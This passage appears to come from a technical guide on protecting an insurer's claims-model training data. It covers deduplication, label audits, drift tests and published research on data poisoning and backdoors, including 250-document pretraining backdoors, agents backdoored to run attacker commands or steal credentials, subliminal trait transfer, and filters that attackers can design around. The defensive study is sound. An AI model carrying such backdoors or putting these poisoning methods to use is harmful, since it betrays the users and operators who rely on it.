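Developers of large language models usually keep one record from each cluster of near-duplicates and delete the others. The insurer should examine the clusters before deleting anything. Nine nearly identical accident descriptions from supposedly unrelated claimants may be a fraud ring's script, and deleting eight of them would remove the pattern the model needs to learn. *FineWeb2* recorded how many copies each cluster had contained, and the insurer should do at least that. It should also check clusters whose members have different labels, because at least one of the labels is probably wrong.

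### Keeping test records out of the training data

Duplicates can also inflate test scores when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test set. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 test records also appear in training. If the model has memorized those and gets 80% of the other 9,000 right, it will score 82%. The extra two points don't measure how well it will handle new claims, but they could determine which of two models the insurer releases.

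The usual check for test questions in training data looks for long runs of identical text. The *MobileLLM-R2* developers removed every training document that shared a sequence of 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test question. This removed 2.3 million documents, or 0.4% of the text. The *Nemotron-CC-Math* team compared meanings instead. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then removed documents whose numbers were very close to those of a test item. This removed less than 0.002% of documents, but most of the source data had already been through such a check. The practice remains standard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, has sections on removing duplicates and test overlap for both the first and last stages of training.

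Many claim notes contain standard sentences from a form, so the insurer should remove these before searching for duplicates, or it will discard thousands of unrelated records. Text matching also won't connect two adjusters' differently worded notes on the same accident, but the insurer can keep them together by assigning each claim, with all its notes, to either training or testing. It should also leave the public web texts out of the test set, because the developer of the downloaded model may have trained it on the same pages.

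### Auditing the labels

Even famous datasets contain many wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Such errors limit what a test can measure. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, notes that scores on some benchmarks stop rising near the ceiling set by the benchmark's labeling errors.

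An audit can begin with a random sample. Suppose the insurer's adjusters relabel 400 of the vendor's records without seeing the original labels, and a senior adjuster settles the disagreements. If 12 of the vendor's labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, and the true rate is probably between 2% and 5%. Across 200,000 records, 3% would be 6,000 wrong labels. Some disagreements will have no right answer, since experienced adjusters can differ over whether a claim looks suspicious. The insurer should count these separately because they call for clearer labeling instructions, not corrections.

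To find individual bad labels, the insurer can train a model on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest. A person then reviews the records where the model predicts a different label with high confidence. Deequ includes a related check that measures how well one column can be predicted from others and can warn if the accuracy drops. These methods work best on scattered mistakes, because a model will learn a mistake that appears often enough and predict the same wrong label.

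A random sample is also poor at finding one dishonest labeler. In the earlier example, a vendor's worker mislabeled 500 of the vendor's 200,000 records, or 0.25%. A sample of 400 would contain one of those records on average, and none 37% of the time. If that worker labeled 4,000 records in all, one in eight of them is wrong, and a sample of 50 from that worker would contain about six bad labels. The insurer should therefore use the vendor's labeling records to sample each labeler's work separately.

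### When the mix of labels changes

Suppose the vendor delivers its records in batches of 20,000. In past batches, 70% of the records were labelled "pay at once", 18% "review" and 12% "investigate". In the latest batch, the shares are 64%, 17% and 19%.

TFDV can measure such a change by the largest difference in any category's share. Here the largest difference is 0.07, the rise in "investigate" from 0.12 to 0.19. If the insurer has set its limit at 0.05, the batch fails.

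Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which they developed to check whether loan applicants still resemble the customers on whom they built a credit model. For each category, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new ÷ old)

The terms for the three labels are about 0.005, 0.001 and 0.032, which add up to a PSI of 0.038. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, so the same batch passes.

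The two tests disagree because they use different scales and nobody chose their limits to match. The first test measures the change in only one category. PSI combines all the categories and takes account of relative change, but its customary alarm threshold is high for data with only three labels. If the other two labels shrank in proportion, the share of "investigate" would have to double to 24% before PSI reached 0.1. The tests can also disagree the other way. If a rare label rose from 0.1% to 4%, the largest change would be only 0.039, but PSI would be about 0.145.

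The customary PSI limits have little theory behind them. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.1 and 0.25 as the boundaries for a small and a substantial change, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the second at 0.2. Neither rule accounts for the number of records or categories. In a batch of 20,000 records with three labels, chance alone would push PSI above about 0.0003 only one time in twenty. The vendor's PSI of 0.038 is more than a hundred times that, so the change is real even though it falls below the 0.1 boundary.

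A statistical test would have the opposite fault of flagging trivial changes in large samples. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds the change statistically significant, but no bank would rebuild a model over half a percentage point. The researchers suggest two measures that don't depend on sample size. One is a weighted effect size, which is 0.12 for the vendor's batch, above the 0.1 limit that triggers an alarm. The other is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 93% here and easy to explain to a manager.

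The insurer should set its limits based on its own history and the harm an error would do. It can first calculate the largest change for every past batch that proved sound. If none exceeded 0.02, a warning at 0.02 and a halt at 0.05 would cause few false alarms. The potential harm may justify stricter limits. If the insurer receives 100,000 claims a year and the model learns to investigate 19% of them instead of 12%, the insurer would open 7,000 more investigations a year, each delaying a customer's payment.

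The head of claims is the right person to choose the limits because they have to answer for those delays. The data team can supply the history. Most managers have no opinion on a PSI of 0.1, but they can say how many needless investigations they would tolerate. Someone outside the project should approve any exception.

The insurer has to test each batch separately, because the 1,400 extra "investigate" labels change the share across the full million records by only 0.14 percentage points. It should also compare each batch with both the previous batch and a fixed reference. With only the previous batch for comparison, a share that rises one point a month will not trip a five-point limit even after a year.

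### Drift or attack

A failed comparison doesn't show what caused the change. NSA and its partners suggest that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change an attack, but they give no measurements to support this rule of thumb.

The rule has some support, but innocent causes of abrupt change are much more common than attacks at most companies. Schelter and colleagues found that sudden jumps in controversial posts on Reddit discussion boards coincided with days on which many users were deleted, and they concluded that trolls were responsible. But the agencies' own examples of drift include a switch from miles to kilometers and a company merger, both of which can change data overnight. If an insurer has twenty abrupt changes in a year and one is an attack, any given change has a 95% chance of being innocent.

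The other half of the rule is more dangerous because an attacker who knows it can go slowly. Someone submitting false corrections to the insurer's model could add ten a day, and the change would look like ordinary drift. An attacker could also relabel equal numbers of records in both directions, which would leave each label's share unchanged. The speed of a change therefore helps investigators decide how urgently to look into it, but not whether someone caused it on purpose.

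The insurer can learn more by having its own adjusters relabel 200 records from an old batch and 200 from the new one, mixed together so that nobody knows which is which. If the adjusters also find many more suspicious claims in the new batch, the claims themselves have changed, perhaps because a hailstorm led to many doubtful roof repairs. If they don't, the vendor's labeling has changed. The insurer can then break down the vendor's labels by worker. A rise in suspicious labels across all the workers suggests new instructions, while a rise from only one worker suggests a misunderstanding or deliberate mislabeling.

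None of these checks will reveal a small, targeted attack. Suppose an attacker alters 250 of the insurer's 1,000,000 records, a number from the experiments covered in "How much poisoned data an attack needs". Even if all 250 move to the same label, that label's share changes by only 250 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.025 percentage points. The insurer's five-point limit is 200 times larger. If all 250 arrive in a single batch of 20,000, the share changes by 1.25 points, which is still below the limit.

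Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because a limit low enough to catch the 250 records would constantly raise alarms on clean data. If the insurer drew a fresh million claims from the same population, a label with a 12% share would typically vary by about 0.03 percentage points by chance.

A narrower count is more likely to reveal the poisoned records. If all 250 name one repair shop that normally appears in 300 records, a count of labels by shop would change sharply. But the insurer would have to run that count for every shop, doctor, lawyer and unusual phrase in its data, and the attacker's trigger might be something it never thought to count. The methods in "Detecting poisoned data before training" try to find such groups without knowing the trigger in advance.

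## How much poisoned data an attack needs

The insurer's checks on its label mix would miss 250 altered records, a realistic number for an attack. In the largest published experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model the researchers trained. Other attacks need far more or somewhat fewer, depending mainly on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### Four aims and the access each requires

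An attacker who only wants to make a model worse has to corrupt a lot of data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with varying shares of corruption, all larger than those used in backdoor studies. They measured the damage by perplexity on clean text, which is higher when a model predicts the next word less well. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. This attacker therefore needs write access to a large part of the dataset or to a script that processes all of it.

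In a targeted error, the model gets one kind of input wrong. The attacker has to relabel only the records of that kind, such as the 48 trucks in Dahme's sound recordings.

To use a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data and later to the live input, where the trigger has to appear. Getting the trigger into live input is hard at many companies but easy at an insurer, because anyone can file a claim and write whatever they like in it.

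An attacker can plant a false belief in a model without using a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who posts comments on websites in the hope that AI developers will copy the pages. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations on saved pages, 72% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page will reach the final data. To get 250 poisoned pages into that data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 pages that accept comments.

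The researchers also trained models on comments that favored one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the preference for the favored company rose from 52.5% to 71.5% when the comments made up 0.1% of the training text. But after further training on clean examples of following instructions, the preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. An insurer that downloads a model after this further training would inherit little of the planted preference if larger models behave the same way.

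### The near-constant number

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean about 155,000 documents of typical length. Larger models train on more text, so by this reasoning they should be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, using models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents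 into the data at random and ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and poison count three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers gave each model 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

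The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they train on. They saw the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success still depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same training step, so the number of steps that include poison may matter too.

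### Fine-tuning and later clean training

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the insurer's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed. They fitted this formula to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of poisoned examples:

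success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^p))

For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 35 in a dataset of 1,000,000. The second figure is extrapolated well beyond the data, and the researchers warn that small changes in their method could produce a different formula. Still, the formula is no reason to think that a million records would protect the insurer.

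The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The number needed depended much more on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Cutting the rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90.

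Clean data weakened the attack more when it came after the poisoned data. When Llama was trained on the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. The German backdoor in the pretraining experiment also faded with further clean training, but slowly. The insurer could train on its web texts first and its most trusted notes last. This takes little effort, but it's untested as a defense for a claims model, and it would backfire if the trusted notes were the poisoned ones.

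Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and a model with 13 billion weights is small compared with today's largest models. Anthropic says it isn't clear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behavior. The study also didn't show that its pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That question is covered in "Testing the trained model and recovering from poisoned data".

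### More harmful behavior

Several 2026 studies tested more harmful behaviors, although on small models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) poisoned the pretraining data of AI agents that run commands on a user's computer, then trained the agents further on clean data. It counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) fine-tuned an agent to send its user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a certain year. It ran 161 experiments with different numbers of clean and poisoned examples. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, so the input didn't need to contain a suspicious word.

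| Experiment | Triggered behavior | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
| *MetaBackdoor*, fine-tuning | Attacker's chosen behavior | 90 | 91% success on average |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Steals credentials | About 1,000 | Often worked; never below 750 |
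| Hu and colleagues, pretraining | Runs attacker's command | 2,500 | 1.4% success in a single run |

Therefore, 250 documents is not a general threshold. With a rare string as the trigger, Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data, to reach 20% in the same single-run comparison. The same share reached 92.7% in the largest model when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. They didn't test the file path with less poisoned data, so 2,500 documents might reach much more than 1.4% with that trigger.

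Larger models were easier to poison in this work. With the file path, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% in one with 4 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than one with 1.5 billion. The insurer shouldn't assume that a bigger base model is safer.

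### Whether clean data dilutes poison

The NSA and its partners advise organizations to outnumber poisoned samples with clean ones. This remains good advice against general damage, which depends on the corrupted share of the data, but it is less effective against planted preferences. When Graf and colleagues cut the share of poisoned text a hundredfold, the effect on their largest model, measured before instruction training, fell only from 19.0 to 11.2 percentage points.

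The advice mostly fails against backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues found that more clean data didn't prevent the attack and helped hide it. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them easy to catch. An attacker who adds 250 records to the insurer's million doesn't need to supply clean data, because the insurer's own records help hide the backdoor.

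Clean data can even create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers generated by another model that had instructions to answer in German. The prompts for these lists all mentioned the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from prompts without that name to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael.

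Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show what the German goes with, because every one of them contains both the name and the number task. The clean examples contain the task without the name, so they single out the name. A simple formula expresses the idea:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

L is the share of the trait that the model shows after the trigger, and P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants a and c reflect how readily the model links the trait to the task or to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% when the model trains on 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 similar clean examples are added.

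The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, which is closer to the insurer's model. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all "7". The patch caused the classifier to label other digits "7" 9.8% of the time. This rate rose to 60.5% when the training data included 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4.

The researchers used small models and poisoned data that they built themselves, and other experiments found that dilution does help. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which a backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the human preference data was poisoned. The insurer should still collect more good claim notes because they make the model more accurate, but it shouldn't count them as protection against a backdoor. The most useful clean records would contain the trigger and have the right label, but the insurer can't deliberately collect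 those without knowing the trigger.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

The German experiment relied on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though no reader could see the trait there. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls, have it continue lists of numbers, and delete any answers that refer to owls. They then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers. In the original work, the student also came to prefer owls.

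The teacher and the student have to share a base model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student on its own answers. A second model scored those answers, but the student never saw any text from it. The second model's hidden preference still reached the student when the two shared a base model, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the two models had different bases.

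The effect occurs with text as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, despite filters meant to remove any sign of those preferences. The experiments tested only preferences for animals, and transmission was strong for two of the five animals.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and reports that it disappears when all the weights are trained. Clarke and colleagues did see the effect when training all the weights, but it usually faded later in training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as brittle, citing two other studies. These findings are of limited reassurance to an insurer,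 which may well use LoRA to save money.

If the insurer uses a language model to write extra examples of rare claims, an easy precaution is to choose one built on a different base model from the one it is fine-tuning. The same goes for any model the vendor's labelers use. A different base model doesn't remove mistakes or biases that are visible in the text, so someone still has to read a sample.

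### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence of poisoning in the real world. Researchers planted the poison in all the experiments above, and Graf and colleagues avoided posting on live websites. Neither New Zealand's guidance nor the study of expired web domains identified a real case.

The lack of known cases doesn't prove that attacks are rare. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one percentage point of clean ones on general tests, so a company with such a model might never suspect anything. But Anthropic points out that attackers have always had more difficulty getting text into the training data than producing enough of it. Malicious software packages, by contrast, hit several AI projects in 2026 alone. An insurer with a limited budget should deal with packages and stolen keys first, then add inexpensive data checks.

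### The insurer's three sources

The 700,000 claim notes are the easiest source for an insider to poison, because an adjuster both writes the note and decides the label. An adjuster who handles 1,000 claims a year could produce 250 poisoned records in three months, or less than 0.04% of the notes. A claimant can supply the trigger but not the label, so a fraud ring would have to get each of its claims through an adjuster first. An attacker could reach 250 records faster, in 25 days, by submitting ten false corrections a day to the model's decisions.

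A dishonest labeler working on the vendor's 200,000 records controls the labels but not the text. If that person labels 4,000 records, the trigger would have to appear in at least one in 16 of them to give the attacker 250 poisoned records. An obscure repair shop wouldn't appear nearly that often, but a common car model might. Someone who can edit the vendor's files could insert any trigger, although the insurer would notice the changed text when it compared hashes. A contract that allows 1% wrong labels would permit 2,000 errors, which is more than any successful fine-tuning attack in the table needed. The insurer should also set error limits for each labeler and each type of claim.

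An outsider controls the content of the 100,000 web texts, but the insurer's own staff label them. The attacker therefore needs stories that all mention the same shop and that an honest reader would label "pay at once". If the texts come from 300 sites, the average site supplies 333, so controlling one site could be enough. A limit of 50 texts per site would force the attacker to control five sites, but it would shrink the collection to 15,000 texts at most. Removing reader comments before saving each page, as Graf and colleagues suggest, discards much less data and shuts out attackers who don't control a site.

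## Detecting poisoned data before training

Reading a random sample is a slow way to find poisoned records when they are rare. Suppose 250 of an insurer's 1,000,000 records are poisoned. The probability that a random sample of n records contains none of them is about (1 − 0.00025)ⁿ, so adjusters would have to read roughly 12,000 records for a 95% chance of including at least one. At two minutes per record, that would take 400 hours, and the sample would contain only three poisoned records on average.

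The reader also has to recognize a poisoned record. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which people could identify only 4.45% of poisoned code samples. If adjusters did no better with claim notes, they would have to read more than 200,000 of them. The insurer needs software to flag suspicious records, and the available methods use different criteria.

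### Filters that read the text

The simplest filters compare how often each word appears in the new data and in a trusted dataset, then flag records containing words that are far more common in the new data. This works if the attacker's trigger is a fixed, unusual string.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a word filter on data for fine-tuning language models. The filter caught every example poisoned with a standard backdoor, which used an invented word as its trigger, and flagged no clean ones. The second test was a covert attack that used ordinary-looking answers to give a model a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom. The filter flagged 4% to 5% of those poisoned examples and 3.6% of clean ones, which is barely better than chance.

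The covert attack would be of little use to someone who can change only 250 of the insurer's records. Its effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not the number of poisoned examples, and most of the datasets in these tests were entirely poisoned. The result matters more to a company that trains on text from another model. The hidden preference passed between models built on different base models, so choosing a text generator with a different base is a weaker precaution than the research on subliminal learning suggested.

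Other filters measure perplexity and flag text that a language model predicts poorly, on the assumption that a trigger will look out of place. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this with false alarms limited to 5%. On one set of exam-style questions, the filter caught 2.80% of the poisoned examples, fewer than random selection would have. The poisoned text was easier to predict than the clean text.

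A related filter flags examples whose answers a partly trained model predicts badly. It ranked almost every poisoned example as less suspicious than the clean ones. Reversing the ranking would have exposed the poisoned examples, but a defender would have to know in advance to reverse it.

Many developers also keep only well-written text and then remove harmful content. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) argues that looking for openly harmful content isn't enough to find poisoned data. This limitation is even clearer at an insurer, where a poisoned record may be a normal claim note with a plausible but false label.

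Outlier detection is more general. It converts each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then flags the records farthest from the rest. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried several detection methods. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of poison that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On this data, a detector that flagged 100 records, 38 of them poisoned, would score 0.38.

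That test was also easier than the insurer's task because the share of poisoned data was nearly 80 times as high. A claims dataset also contains many legitimate outliers, such as a fire on a houseboat. If the insurer deletes every unusual claim, the model will learn least about the claims that adjusters find hardest.

### Looking inside a trial model

Several methods train a model on the suspect data, then examine its internal features, the numbers it computes between reading an input and giving an answer. The insurer would train a trial model, use it to inspect the data, and delete that model before training the one it plans to release. A full-size trial run would add roughly $960 to $1,280 at the rental prices quoted earlier. A smaller model would be cheaper, but it might not learn the same backdoor.

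Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced one of the best-known methods. It works on the records with one label at a time:

1. Collect the trial model's internal features for each record and subtract the average for that label.
2. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
3. Score each record by how far it lies from the average along that direction.
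4. Remove the records with the highest scores, and train a new model when every label is done.

The score for record x is:

score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

R(x) stands for the record's features, R̄ for the average and v for the direction in which the features vary most. The method assumes that a trigger predicts the attacker's label so reliably that training makes the model respond to it strongly. This response separates poisoned records from clean ones with the same label. The user has to guess the largest number of poisoned records an attacker could have added, because the method removes 1.5 times that many records.

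The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label, and the method usually removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case in their main results, it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the backdoor in that case worked on only 2% of test images, close to the 1.2% error rate of a clean model.

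A much smaller share of poison is harder to find. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if

(distance between their averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is a limit on how much each group varies in any direction. At a share of 5%, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. If 700,000 of the insurer's records carry the label "pay at once" and 250 of them are poisoned, the required distance is about 130σ. The method can succeed at shorter distances, since the proof gives only a sufficient condition. But in a dataset this large, the direction of greatest variation may well reflect the difference between car and home claims.

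The method also failed against a subtler attack a year later. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on sets of 800 images, each containing 100 poisoned ones. The method removed 135 images from each set, but in most tests none of those were poisoned. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones.

Le and colleagues retested the method on models that work with program code and found that its results depended heavily on its settings. Other settings worked better than the usual ones in two-thirds of the attack scenarios. In one case, the backdoor still worked every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. No settings were best against every attack, so a company that doesn't know what the attacker did can't be sure which to choose. They also found that the share of poison removed was a poor guide to whether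 the backdoor would survive. Their tests removed 10% or 15% of the data, and at those rates the insurer would lose at least 100,000 records.

Activation clustering uses the same kind of trial model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) splits the records with each label into two groups, using the features from the model's last internal layer. Clean records tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned ones formed a small group of their own. To check a suspicious group, the researchers trained another model without it, then used that model to label the removed records. If the new model labels most of them "investigate" although their original label is "pay at once", the group is probably poisoned.

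Clustering worked well on images and on movie reviews where the trigger was a signature, but it always produces two groups, even from clean data. With 250 poisoned records among 700,000, it would probably split the data along some ordinary difference and leave the poisoned records inside a very large group.

In 2026, Draganov and colleagues tried both methods on their covert attack, and the preference survived. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it appears, because they took the features from a general-purpose text model that had never trained on the poisoned data. The original methods depend on that training to make the trigger stand out.

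*GradSentry* (2026) describes a newer method that calculates how each example would change the model's weights during fine-tuning. Poisoned examples tended to produce changes spread across more independent directions, and the method uses the data to set its own threshold for flagging them. It reportedly works against different attacks, with different proportions of poisoned data, and on small datasets, so it's a reasonable candidate for the insurer to try. It can need a lot of memory. Its tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training the insurer is doing, in which a model learns from examples paired with correct answers.

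### Influence estimates

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model's output would change if one training example were added or removed (*IF-GUIDE*, 2025). If the insurer's trial model wrongly approved a claim, the insurer could use these estimates to rank the million training records by how much each contributed to that answer.

The ranking works best when someone already has a suspicious answer to investigate. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. The paper's method uses the model's internal features and how sensitive its answer is to them. Given an input that set off the backdoor, the method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods based on how each example would change the weights did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. Before release, the insurer won't have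 an input that sets off the backdoor unless it guesses the trigger, so the paper's method is more useful after an incident.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) measures each example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, so it doesn't need a known bad answer. In its summarization tests, poisoned examples had unusually high influence, and the calculation took less than an hour for a model with 400 million weights. But a backdoor that activates only on one repair shop's name should have little effect on clean documents that don't mention the shop. The approach therefore seems better suited to poison that changes a model's general behavior.

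Researchers have also questioned whether influence estimates are accurate. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions identified poisoned examples well when there was one trigger but much less accurately when there were several. A simple comparison of internal features did better. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled selections of data to test whether the examples rated influential were relevant. On average they were, but they didn't always contain the property the researchers were looking for. A high score is a reason to read a record, but it shouldn't be enough to accuse its author.

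### Review by a language model

A language model can read all million records, flag suspicious ones, and explain why. When Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini this way, it caught every example of the standard backdoor but also flagged 6% of the other examples in that dataset, some of which were objectionable for different reasons. At that rate, the insurer would have about 60,000 false alarms.

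The reviewing model caught no more than 1.2% of the examples in the covert attack. Even when the researchers told it how the attack worked and which subject the attacker favored, it caught only 1.4% to 5.8%. After training on the remaining examples, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favorite religion 66% of the time, compared with 64% when the researchers had instead removed a random tenth of the data.

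Part of the problem is that the reviewing model judges examples one at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that an attack can consist entirely of individually harmless examples. One repair-shop claim labeled "pay at once" is unremarkable, but 250 such claims from the same shop without one investigation should attract attention. The insurer can give the model groups of records that share a shop, doctor or labeler, along with each group's label counts.

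*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) gives an AI agent the dataset and copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning. The agent can investigate a suspicious record by prompting both copies, and then assigns the fine-tuning job a risk level.

Because claimants can hide instructions in what they write, the reviewing model should have no tools and return only a score and a reason. The insurer should run it inside the training environment, since sending a million claim notes to an outside service would create a new way for them to leak.

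### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter works can often design poisoned data that passes it. A filter that caught every known attack last year may therefore miss most of the poisoned data in the next attack. A vendor's claim of "99% detection" means little unless the test included attackers who knew about the product.

The insurer can make such attacks harder by keeping its thresholds private and using filters that rely on different signals. But it shouldn't estimate the filters' combined miss rate by multiplying their individual rates. Two filters that each miss 10% of ordinary poisoned records might together miss only 1%, but an attacker who knows about both can design records that pass both. The insurer also needs controls that don't depend on what a record looks like, such as limits on how many records one site or labeler can supply.

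### A vote among 250 models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that guarantees a limit on the effect of poisoned records without identifying them. The method uses a hash of each record to assign it to one of k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and returns the answer with the most votes. Because each record belongs to only one part, adding a poisoned record can change only one model's vote.

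Suppose the insurer uses 250 parts. For one claim, 160 models vote "investigate", 89 vote "pay at once" and one votes "review". At worst, each poisoned record added to the data turns one "investigate" vote into a vote for "pay at once", which reduces the lead of 71 votes by two. After 35 such changes the count is 125 to 124, and "investigate" still wins. A 36th could reverse the result. The guarantee is half the lead, rounded down:

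(160 − 89) ÷ 2 = 35.5, so 35 records

This figure covers records that an attacker inserts or deletes. An altered record counts twice because its hash can change and move it to another part, so two models may change their votes. The guarantee therefore covers only 17 altered records. The insurer can get a stronger guarantee against dishonest labelers, who control the labels but not the text. If it computes the hash from the text alone, a relabeled record stays in the same part, so the guarantee covers 35 false labels.

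This guarantee applies even if the insurer's data is already poisoned. If the dataset contains up to 35 inserted records, removing them wouldn't change the models' decision on this claim. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the protection also covers backdoors, because the models vote on the claim with the trigger in it. However, if all 250 models start from the same backdoored base model that the insurer downloaded, they could all be wrong.

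Even with a unanimous vote, the guarantee covers at most half as many inserted records as there are parts, so 250 parts can cover at most 125 records. To cover 250 records, the insurer would need at least 500 parts and an almost unanimous vote.

Accuracy is the main cost. With 250 parts, each of the insurer's models learns from about 4,000 records. If 2% of claims deserve a fraud investigation, each model sees about 80 of them. Levine and Feizi's results show how much the difficulty of the task matters:

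| Task | Parts | Accuracy | Inserted or deleted images covered for at least half the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
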